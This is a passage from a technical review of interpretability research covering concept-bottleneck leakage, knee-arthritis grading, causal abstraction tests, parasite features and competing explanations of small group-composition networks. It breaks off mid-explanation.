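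A second measure uses concepts that ought to be useless. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the *k* concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers to predict the answer from only the first ℓ concepts. One classifier gets the true values and the other gets the network's scores. If the scores for irrelevant concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, they contain something extra. Debole and colleagues compute this gap for every ℓ from 1 to *k*, using the F₁ score (which balances missed cases against false alarms), and combine the results as

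leakage = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (*k* − Σ *F*_ℓ),

where *F*_ℓ is the F₁ score from the true values. The measure runs from 0 to 1.

For standard bottlenecks with expert labels, the measured leakage was 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on computer-drawn objects and 0.41 on photographs of celebrities. The celebrity task was to predict a person's recorded gender from 39 other attributes, and most of the leaked information was in the scores for "big lips" and "bald". The task with the drawn objects was to predict whether a picture contained a red pill, which the true concepts fully determine. This kind of leakage can therefore occur when no concept is missing, since the score for an irrelevant concept may contain information about a relevant one. A positive value shows that the scores don't mean what they should, but not that the theory lacks a variable.

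Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, count only information that the true concepts lack:

*I*(*y*; ĉ | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | ĉ, *c*).

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the quantities after the bar are known. If the true concepts fully determine the answer, the first term is zero and so is the leakage. In tests on artificial data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the true leakage, but a few were negative, which true leakage cannot be.

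Ordinary test scores can miss leakage completely. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two bottlenecks on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the networks were given the true concepts, the one with λ = 0.1 did as well as a final layer trained on true concepts, but the one with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short.

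### What makes a bottleneck leak

Parisini and colleagues then looked for the causes of leakage. They measured how much more information about the answer there is in a concept's score than in the concept's true value, and how much more information about each other there is in the scores than in the true values. They counted one kind of model as leakier than another only if at least one measure was clearly higher and the other was not clearly lower.

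In one experiment, Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five data sets: three artificial ones, the birds, and images of skin lesions. A final layer trained on the true concept values was right essentially every time with all the concepts, and between 66 and 84 percent of the time with the reduced sets. They trained bottlenecks on each data set with a low, an intermediate and a high λ, which made 15 classes of model. The incomplete concepts caused more leakage in 14 of the 15, and the increase was significant at low and intermediate λ.

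In another experiment they kept all the concepts but made the final layer too simple. The answer depended non-linearly on the concepts, but the final layer could compute only weighted sums. Given the true concepts, such a layer was right 69 to 86 percent of the time. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 classes of model (three artificial data sets with three values of λ each). Like the linear Othello probes, a linear final layer can't multiply two concepts together. In a bottleneck, though, the concept predictor can do the multiplication and encode the result in its scores.

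Leakage can therefore come from a missing variable or from a wrong relation between the right variables, and the amount of leakage doesn't show which. Parisini and colleagues recommend training a series of increasingly flexible final layers on the true concepts. If a flexible layer succeeds where a simple one failed, the simple layer was the problem. If none succeeds, the concepts are probably incomplete. Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never to zero, so it doesn't replace this test.

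### Can leakage be benign?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than treat it as a defect to remove, as most do. Labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, so real concept sets are usually incomplete. A bottleneck without leakage must then be inaccurate, and few people will accept an inaccurate model in exchange for a clearer explanation.

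His proposal is to keep the extra information where corrections won't destroy it. Suppose that the network's representation of each concept has two components, a part C̄ᵢ that changes when a user corrects the concept, and a residual Rᵢ that does not. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) and

*I*(*Y*; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ).

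The first condition, *sufficiency*, requires the residuals to contain everything in the input that bears on the answer and is absent from the concepts. The second, *localisation*, requires the changeable part of each concept to add as much information about the answer as the true concept would, given the other concepts. (The subscript −i means all the concepts except the *i*th.) The "tops" scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 are not benign, because correcting them all to 1 erases the type of garment, whereas storing the type in a separate number would be benign.

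To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers that the network gives after a full set of corrections. At that point the final layer has the true concepts and the residuals, so the lowest error it can reach is

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

Training can't change the first term on the right, so it can lower the error only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals. Assuming localisation, this proves that the penalty promotes sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation should also arise, because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

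He tested the penalty on bird identification, using 22 of the 112 attributes. A network with 500 unlabelled units added identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck, and the two predicted the 22 attributes about equally well. The network with the added units also responded well to corrections.

The most practical objection to leakage is that it makes corrections unpredictable. Parisini and colleagues imagine a network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the network may encode signs of spread in the grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly delete them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky networks almost stop responding to corrections when concepts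 are missing, but he found that his penalty restored the response, which refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections.

However, a good response to corrections is weaker evidence than it seems. Parisini and colleagues studied *concept embedding models*, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022. These compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Since the network processes the picture, it can often predict which list an accurate correction would select, and can put more information about the answer in that list. The correction then improves the answer partly by passing on information the network had already extracted from the picture. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of their five data sets.

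Critics also say leakage makes a network uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this claim without an agreed measure of interpretability, and that leaky networks do well on the usual substitute measures. For example, he compared the five largest weights leading to each species in his network and in the independently trained bottleneck. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as between two independently trained bottlenecks (4.5) and far more than without the penalty (2.0). This is good evidence that his network uses the 22 attributes in a similar way. But the five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of the 500 unlabelled units, which presumably account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

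A related complaint is that users cannot reconstruct how a leaky network reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no bottleneck with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. This reply seems to conflate explaining birds with explaining the network. A bottleneck without leakage explains birds poorly, but it fully explains how its final layer gets from concepts to a species. Leakage improves the answers but makes that explanation incomplete. The better choice depends on whether the user mainly wants a correct answer or an explanation of the network.

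Some critics worry that leakage lets a network rely on accidental patterns that will fail in new conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but points out that it applies to neural networks in general.

### A side channel as a discrepancy term

This dispute is partly about the definition of leakage. The 500 unlabelled units are a *side channel*, a declared route from the input to the answer that bypasses the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage, but Kalampalikis and colleagues do not, because a model with a side channel can legitimately be more accurate than its concepts alone would allow.

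In the simplest case, a network with one concept and a side channel computes

ŷ = *wc* + *r*(*x*).

This has the form of Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, with the concept *c* and its weight *w* in place of the theory and the side channel *r* in place of the discrepancy. It shares that equation's weakness, because the data don't determine how much of the answer belongs to the concept. Since the network can compute the concept from the input, changing *w* to *w*′ and *r*(*x*) to *r*(*x*) + (*w* − *w*′)*c* leaves every answer the same. As Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020, a user therefore can't cleanly correct one concept if the side channel may also use information about it.

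Kalampalikis and colleagues discourage this by switching off the whole side channel at random during training, with probability *p*. In the simple case, training then minimises

(1 − *p*) × error of [*wc* + *r*(*x*)] + *p* × error of [*wc*].

A sufficiently flexible side channel can minimize the first error for any *w*, so the second term alone determines *w*. The concept gets the weight with which it predicts best by itself. This amounts to L₂ calibration and has the same bias. If a missing variable tends to co-occur with the concept, the concept's weight reflects the effects of both.

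The algebra may also explain why, on the incomplete clothing data, the network stayed about as accurate as an unrestricted one even when *p* was close to 1, a result that surprised Kalampalikis and colleagues. But real side channels are not perfectly flexible. In the experiments, a higher *p* increased the concepts' share of the network's predictive power and made corrections more effective.

An explicit side channel has an advantage over hidden leakage, because a researcher can switch it off and see what changes. Kalampalikis and colleagues' own clothing network was right 92.4 percent of the time with its side channel, compared with 57.1 percent for a version built without one. The side channel's output varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which they can. This variation showed where the vocabulary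 was lacking, much as a plot of the discrepancy would for a simulator. The side channel did not supply the missing concepts, and Parisini and colleagues note that there is still no general method for interpreting the contents of such channels.

### A knee grade that could not fail its own test

All of these checks evaluate a bottleneck's concepts by the answer the network is supposed to give. They are of little use if that answer comes from the same theory as the concepts, as it did in the knee example.

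Radiologists rate arthritis of the knee with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957 and runs from 0 to 4. *ClinNet* (2026) describes it as the gold standard for judging severity on X-rays, but also as subjective, with notable disagreement between readers. Koh and colleagues' data set had 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. They trained the network on 21,340 of these and kept the rest for validation and testing. The ten concepts described bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists also assessed these features, and they use them directly when they assign the grade.

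The concept labels depended on the grade. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists recorded the features only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set these features to zero. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades.

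Suppose an X-ray shows painful damage that the grading scheme leaves out. Radiologists ignore it when they assign the grade, so a network can't predict the grade better by detecting it. In symbols, the grade *Y* is roughly a function of the concepts *C*, so *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is close to zero whatever else the X-ray *X* contains.

Every test available to Koh and colleagues would then support the theory. Detecting the ignored damage would not help an unrestricted network predict the grade, and theirs did no better than the bottleneck. Encoding the damage in the concept scores would not help the bottleneck either, so a test for leakage would not reveal it. Correcting the concepts improves the predictions because the radiologists' concepts predict the radiologists' grades. Testing on new patients would not reveal the damage if radiologists graded them by the same rules. The experiment achieved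 its aim of predicting the grade, but its success can't show that the grade captures what is wrong with a knee.

A different network, published in 2021, was trained on X-rays from the same data set, mainly to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee. The researchers wanted to explain why Black patients report more pain than others, a gap of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, which suggested that most of the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Comparing patients with the same network score reduced it to 6.1. The table shows the share of each gap that the two measures accounted for in 1,295 patients who were not in the training data, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

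| Gap in reported pain | Kellgren-Lawrence grade | Network trained on pain |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 9% (3 to 16) | 43% (33 to 56) |
| Lower and higher income | 16% (5 to 29) | 32% (18 to 50) |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% (−1 to 18) | 30% (18 to 44) |

The network accounted for 4.7 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did (3.2 to 11.8). Its advantage survived when the researchers sorted its scores into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, so it did not come only from using a finer scale. The scores also still predicted pain after the researchers controlled for patients' race, income and education, so the network was not only recognising these from the images. When trained without any Black patients, the network reduced the racial gap by 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times when trained on equally large,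 diverse sets.

The network's scores predicted pain as strongly after the researchers controlled for the grade and 18 other X-ray features as they did before. This implies that the standard concepts are incomplete for pain, though they are nearly complete for the grade. A bottleneck that had to predict pain through those concepts would have to lose accuracy or leak. However, the records list most of these features as zero for patients who never reached grade 2, so some of what the network found in those patients may be mild damage that radiologists would recognise but had not recorded.

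Nobody knows which features of the knee the network used. It explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the grade, and the researchers called for tests on independent groups of patients. The grade describes visible damage to the joint and was never a measure of pain, but doctors and researchers have used it as if it captured everything in the knee that could cause pain. The grade also affects treatment. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) notes that patients typically need a grade of at least 3 to be considered for a knee replacement. In a simulation that replaced the grade with the pain network's scores, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery rose from 11 to 22 percent.

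Most research still uses the grade as its target. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review, counted 28 studies that rated severity by this grade and listed only three uses of patients' own reports. *Knee-xRAI* also predicts the grade from clinical features. When its developers withheld the evidence about the joint space, the share of grade 4 knees it identified fell from 88 percent to zero. They take this as confirmation that the system relies on the same feature as clinicians do. But narrowing of the joint space is part of the definition of grades 2 to 4, so a system that predicts those grades well would have to rely on it whether or not it causes knee pain.

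## What does a causal abstraction test show when the high-level theory is wrong?

The knee grade passed every test because the concepts and the answer came from the same theory. Causal abstraction looks like a harder test, because the network usually learned its task without the theory, and the test checks the theory's rule as well as its variables. But someone must first choose the alignment map between activations and variables, and the result depends heavily on how much freedom they have.

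### One swap, step by step

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items, each a short list of numbers. The right answer is "yes" if both the left pair and the right pair match or if neither does, and "no" if only one does. In one theory of how a network solves this, it computes two internal variables, *L* (whether the left pair matches) and *R* (whether the right pair matches), and answers "yes" when they agree.

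To test *L*, the researcher needs two inputs. Let the *base* be (p, p, q, r), where only the left pair matches, and the *source* (s, t, u, u), where only the right pair does. The right answer to both is "no". The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations thought to represent *L*.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
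3. Read the network's answer.
4. Make the same swap in the theory. *L* now comes from the source and *R* from the base, so both are "no match". They agree, and the theory predicts "yes".

If the network also answers "yes", the swap succeeds. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so the network can't succeed by repeating its usual answer to either one. This procedure is called an *interchange intervention*. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeat a common argument for it, that each component only takes values that some real input would give it. But the combination of values from two inputs may be one that no real input produces.

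Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, guessing gives an IIA of 50 percent. Because IIA is an average, it doesn't show which inputs the theory fails on unless the researcher sorts them by success and failure.

Some wrong theories can be ruled out without a swap. For example, a theory that required both pairs to match would give the wrong answer whenever neither did. Swaps are needed to distinguish theories that give the same answer on every ordinary input but differ in the steps. A rival theory might have the network store the first item itself and do all the comparing at the end. In (p, p, q, r) and (s, s, u, v), both left pairs match, so swapping *L* should change nothing. Swapping the first item would turn the left pair into (s, p), which doesn't match, so the answer should change.

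### Searching for a variable's place in the network

A network may spread one variable over many units. Suppose two units hold 3 and 1 on the base and 1 and 5 on the source, and the network uses their sum for one purpose and their difference (first minus second) for another. Copying only the first unit from the source gives 1 and 1, which changes both the sum and the difference. To change only the sum, the researcher converts the base values to a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, replaces the 4 with the source's 6, and converts back to unit values of 4 and 2.

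Apart from scaling, taking sums and differences amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. *Distributed alignment search* looks for the best rotation in a layer with hundreds or thousands of units. If **h** is the list of activations and *W* is a rotation, the search computes *W***h** for both inputs, copies the first *k* numbers from source to base, where the researcher chooses *k*, and applies the reverse rotation. Training adjusts *W*, but not the network's weights, so that the network's answers after the swaps match the theory's predictions. The final IIA is measured on swaps that weren't used in training.

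The rotation is therefore fitted to the theory's own prediction. Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating variables in language models and found that alignment search worked best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single units. But their benchmark counts a variable as located when changing it has the effect that the causal model predicts, and alignment search optimizes for that same effect.

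### Why an unrestricted map lets every theory pass

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter and colleagues considered what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, perhaps an endless one, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
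- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units and layers to give each of the theory's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the right answers matches the network perfectly under some map. With that map, every swap between inputs, including swaps of several variables at once, has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

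The proof constructs the map so that it translates each ordinary set of activations into a new list of numbers, each of which identifies the input on its own. This is possible because different inputs produce different activations and there are more real numbers than inputs. The number assigned to *L* therefore determines *L*, since it identifies the whole input.

After a swap, one number in the list identifies the source and the others identify the base. No ordinary run produces such a mixed list, so the map's builder can choose which activations it translates back into. The builder works out what the theory predicts for this base and source, and picks activations that lead to that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough to give every mixed list its own. The map is therefore in effect a lookup table of the theory's predictions. For the swap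 above, the mixed list identifies (p, p, q, r) and (s, t, u, u), the theory predicts "yes", and the map translates the list into activations that make the network answer "yes".

This freedom ends when the source and the base are the same input. The list is then unmixed, so the map returns the original activations and the network gives its ordinary answer. This is why the theorem needs the last assumption. A theory that gets the ordinary answers wrong will still fail, but with an unrestricted map, swaps add no information beyond the ordinary answers.

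Some of the assumptions are approximations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption. The third seems to hold in practice, but it can fail in principle because some language models may be unable to produce certain words.

### Networks with random weights pass too

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three approaches on real networks: swapping whole units without a map, using a linear map of the kind that alignment search uses, and using an invertible neural network that could transform the activations nonlinearly. On the matching task, they used a small network with three hidden layers that was right more than 99 percent of the time.

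With linear maps, the theory with *L* and *R* scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An earlier study had found the same pattern, which seems to show where the network stores its variables. With non-linear maps, the pattern disappeared and the theory scored almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

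For the theory that the network stores the first item, IIA stayed near 50 percent with all three kinds of map. Further tests suggested that the activations do contain the first item, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low score to the limited capacity of their map. A low IIA is therefore weak evidence against a theory unless the researcher can rule out a poor map.

They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The theory has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The theory then predicts the other name.

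Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task. Yet with non-linear maps, IIA was 100 percent for all four models when their weights were random. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but its IIA with the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. With linear maps, its IIA roughly followed its accuracy on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

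A model with random weights fails the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But the map has the same freedom whenever the source and the base differ, which probably explains the perfect score. The model has learned nothing about names or gifts, so it can't be tracking who gave what to whom, and the score must come from the map.

The test sentences in this experiment were new, but their names had also appeared in the data used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with new names, no map worked on the random network. On the trained network, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently learned something about particular names.

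### How far does the parallel with calibration go?

Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation has a similar weakness, since every value of θ has some δ that makes it fit. As in the theorem, a free function supplies whatever each candidate lacks, so every candidate can be made to fit perfectly and more data of the same kind can't help us choose between them.

The parallel is looser in other respects. The theorem requires five assumptions, whereas calibration requires only a subtraction. The theorem also leaves open which of the theories that give the right answers is correct, while calibration leaves open the value of a parameter within one theory.

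A discrepancy is a separate term that anyone can inspect, so an engineer can reject a rate for the simple machine if it would require friction to add to the output. An alignment map provides no such term. The nearest equivalent of an implausible discrepancy is an implausibly complicated map, so interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means little unless the researcher also reports how complicated the map was.

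Researchers have no agreed way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any theory. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma in their paper's title, and note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. The problem also has a longer history in philosophy, where Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses these arguments and claims that the issue depends on which operations on a system may count as evidence that it implements a computation.

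### Rival explanations that use only whole units

Swapping only whole units, with no rotation, is about the strictest rule available, but it still does not guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives the example of a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of the many ways to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then combine the results. The two methods have different intermediate steps, so at most one describes what a given set of units does.

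The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by trying every way of assigning their steps to groups of units. They found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent, including at least one for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with the 85 parts of the network that could each compute the function alone. These parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

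Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of perfect assignments, perhaps because it left fewer spare units.

The task must be part of the reason. Apart from added noise, exclusive or has only four possible inputs, so only sixteen pairs of base and source can help tell the algorithms apart. A richer task would allow more revealing swaps. The researchers did find 3,209 working parts in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those parts only had to reproduce the network's outputs, which is an easier test than matching it under swaps.

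They also ask whether it matters if an explanation is unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works, just as physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to know whether a human theory is right about a network. If a rival with different steps passes the same test, the theory's success is no evidence for its own steps.

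### How a linear map can join unrelated pathways

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can make a larger network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. The paper begins with an absurd theory of English in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one ("the man is", "the woman are"). If a language model is given one extra unit that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing later in the model, the model behaves exactly as before. Gender can't affect the model's verbs through this unit, but a linear map can make it look as if it does.

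Let *g* be the extra unit's value, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let *n* be the activation that controls the verb, which is singular when *n* is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. Now choose the map

*u* = *g*, *v* = *n* − *g*,

and treat *u* as the theory's variable. For the man, *u* is −1 and *v* is 0. For the woman, *u* is +1. Swapping the woman's *u* into the man's sentence gives *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. Converting back gives *g* = *u* = 1 and *n* = *v* + *u* = 1, so the verb becomes plural, as the theory predicts. The map carried the change from *g* to *n*, although the model has no such connection.

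Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It requires one direction in the activations that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output. They prove that if the groups are tight enough and far enough apart, an invertible linear map can always join the two directions, even when the network itself never relates them.

A similar result has been proved for rotations, but under stricter conditions. In the example, a swap that moves the activations along a single direction at an angle α to *g* changes *n* by sin α cos α times the difference in *g*, which is never more than half that difference. Here *n* would rise only from −1 to 0, the border between singular and plural. A rotation would succeed if the two groups were further apart.

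The experiments used rotations followed by a small linear step on two of the rotated coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the subject's gender control the verb in sentences not used to fit the map. The theory that gender controls the verb is implausible, and the model's ordinary answers already refute it. Addition is more worrying because the theory there is plausible and gives the right ordinary answers.

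When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the theory that a language model does the same. If so, replacing the model's carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then checked whether the model uses what the map had found. They moved the activations to many points on the two-dimensional plane the map had selected and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, when they tested a variable the model is known to use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the inputs lay in the regions that produced the matching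 outputs. Removing the plane cut accuracy on additions only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1. The same method could make a carry change the answer by numbers other than ten, so it would have appeared to confirm a false theory of arithmetic just as readily.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the variable the map found. It doesn't show that the model adds without carrying, because it might carry using other activations. The researchers also point out that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't fully prove that the part was unused.

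A weakness of their account is that it defines a parasite feature as a link between "causally independent" directions without fully defining independence. They give only conditions that should normally be enough for independence, such as the two directions representing unrelated facts about language. Earlier critics described a related illusion, in which the map combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that is normally dormant. Defenders of alignment search replied that using such directions isn't necessarily a mistake. That reply is weaker for addition, because the model can add almost as well without the plane.

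### What each restriction assumes

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the simple machine's true rate by using what they knew about friction. Each restriction on the alignment map similarly relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and a test that uses the restriction is only as reliable as that assumption.

A test that allows only rotations or other linear maps assumes that a variable occupies straight directions in the activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case, as of 2025, of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. There are clear cases in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence against linearity stronger, and cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. The disagreement is partly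 about what counts as non-linear, because a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

Most searches have used linear methods, so the lack of known non-linear cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Like the Gaussian process with mean zero, the linear restriction reflects a general preference for simplicity rather than knowledge about the system. For the simple machine, that preference favoured the wrong value.

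Testing on new inputs assumes that the network handles them in the same way as old ones, so a real variable will stay in the same place in the network. The map that had worked on the random network failed this test. Mueller and colleagues include such a test in their benchmark, using private data with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. But parasite features passed on new sentences, because the directions they join separate new inputs as well as old ones. Success on new inputs also doesn't show how much of the result comes from a flexible map rather than the network, since such a map could itself learn a rule that applies to new names.

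A researcher can also check the parts of the network that the theory leaves out. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures of an explanation's quality on ten systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an early microprocessor. In six further small experiments, each with a deliberate flaw in the explanation, IIA detected only two of the flaws, partly because it compares only final outputs and so can miss errors in the intermediate steps.

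Their own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six. It also compares intermediate variables, and it disturbs the parts that the theory treats as irrelevant, which should change nothing the theory predicts if it is right about them. The measure usually needed no more than about 30 interventions, but rare failures take more to detect. If a theory is wrong on one input in a hundred, a researcher needs a few hundred random trials to be reasonably sure of seeing a failure.

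This check assumes that the theory names everything that matters to the behaviour, which is a strong requirement for a theory of one small part of a language model. Méloux and colleagues also accept that a complicated enough map could still pass. The only neural networks among their ten systems were built by a compiler from a known program, so we don't yet know how well the measure works on trained networks.

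The last option is to locate the variables by some means other than the theory. A *block* is a group of numbers in a network's activations, or in features derived from them, that together represent one concept. Blocks are identifiable if different training runs are sure to recover the same ones, although the numbers inside a block may differ. Some training methods guarantee this under certain assumptions. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved that the only ways of recoding the numbers that are certain to preserve every causal abstraction built on given blocks are those that rewrite each block separately and then, at most, reorder the numbers.

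If the recoding mixes blocks, an intervention that set one variable to a fixed value can become one that depends on another variable. For example, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be 0 or 1, and replace them with *y*₁, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, and *y*₂ = *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means setting *y*₁ to the value of *y*₂, and recovering *x*₁ takes both *y*₁ and *y*₂.

The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of mixing blocks, because every number in its list identifies the whole input. Fixing the blocks in advance would rule out this map but still allow a concept to have a complicated, non-linear form inside its own block. This is an inference from the two papers, since Zaghw and colleagues do not discuss the theorem. They also take both the blocks and a valid abstraction as given, so their result can't show whether a theory was right.

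Identifying blocks requires its own assumptions, for example that each block contributes separately to the data and that these contributions add up. Zaghw and colleagues ran a test with artificial data that fit these two assumptions exactly. They trained one reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct the data, and kept the four of the ten that did so accurately. Changes to a concept in the reference network carried over to all four with little error. The researchers knew how their data arose, but nobody yet knows as much about which blocks to expect in a language model.

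## How did three explanations of the same kind of small network each fit and still differ?

Networks that learn a small piece of pure mathematics are easier to explain than language models, because researchers understand the task completely and can check every input. In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and gave three different explanations, each with good evidence.

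### The task and the mathematics it needs

The network learns to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs. Given reorderings *x* and *y*, the network must output the single reordering *xy* that has the same effect as doing *y* and then *x*.

Each of its 128 neurons has a number *l*(*x*) for every possible *x*, a number *r*(*y*) for every possible *y*, and an output weight *u*(*z*) for every possible answer *z*. The score of an answer is

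score(*z*) = Σ *u*(*z*) *R*(*l*(*x*) + *r*(*y*)) + a fixed bias for *z*,

where the sum runs over the neurons and *R* again replaces negative numbers with zero. The network gives the answer with the highest score. An explanation has to find a pattern in these numbers that accounts for the right answers.

The 120 reorderings form a *group*, a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 reorderings that leave the fifth object in place. If we follow each of those 24 with a swap of the first and fifth places, we get the 24 reorderings that move the fifth object to first place. This set is a *coset* of the subgroup. The subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where the fifth object can end up. Sorting the reorderings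 by which object arrives in first place instead gives the cosets of a closely related subgroup.

A *representation* assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. For example, each reordering of a list of five numbers can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones. These matrices all leave a list of five equal numbers unchanged, and setting that direction aside leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the *standard* representation. It is *irreducible*, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, the *sign*, assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others.

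### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) and multiplies them to get ρ(*xy*). In their account, it then scores each answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹). The trace of a standard matrix is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. For ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹), the trace is 4 if *z* = *xy*, because every object stays in place, and at most 2 otherwise.

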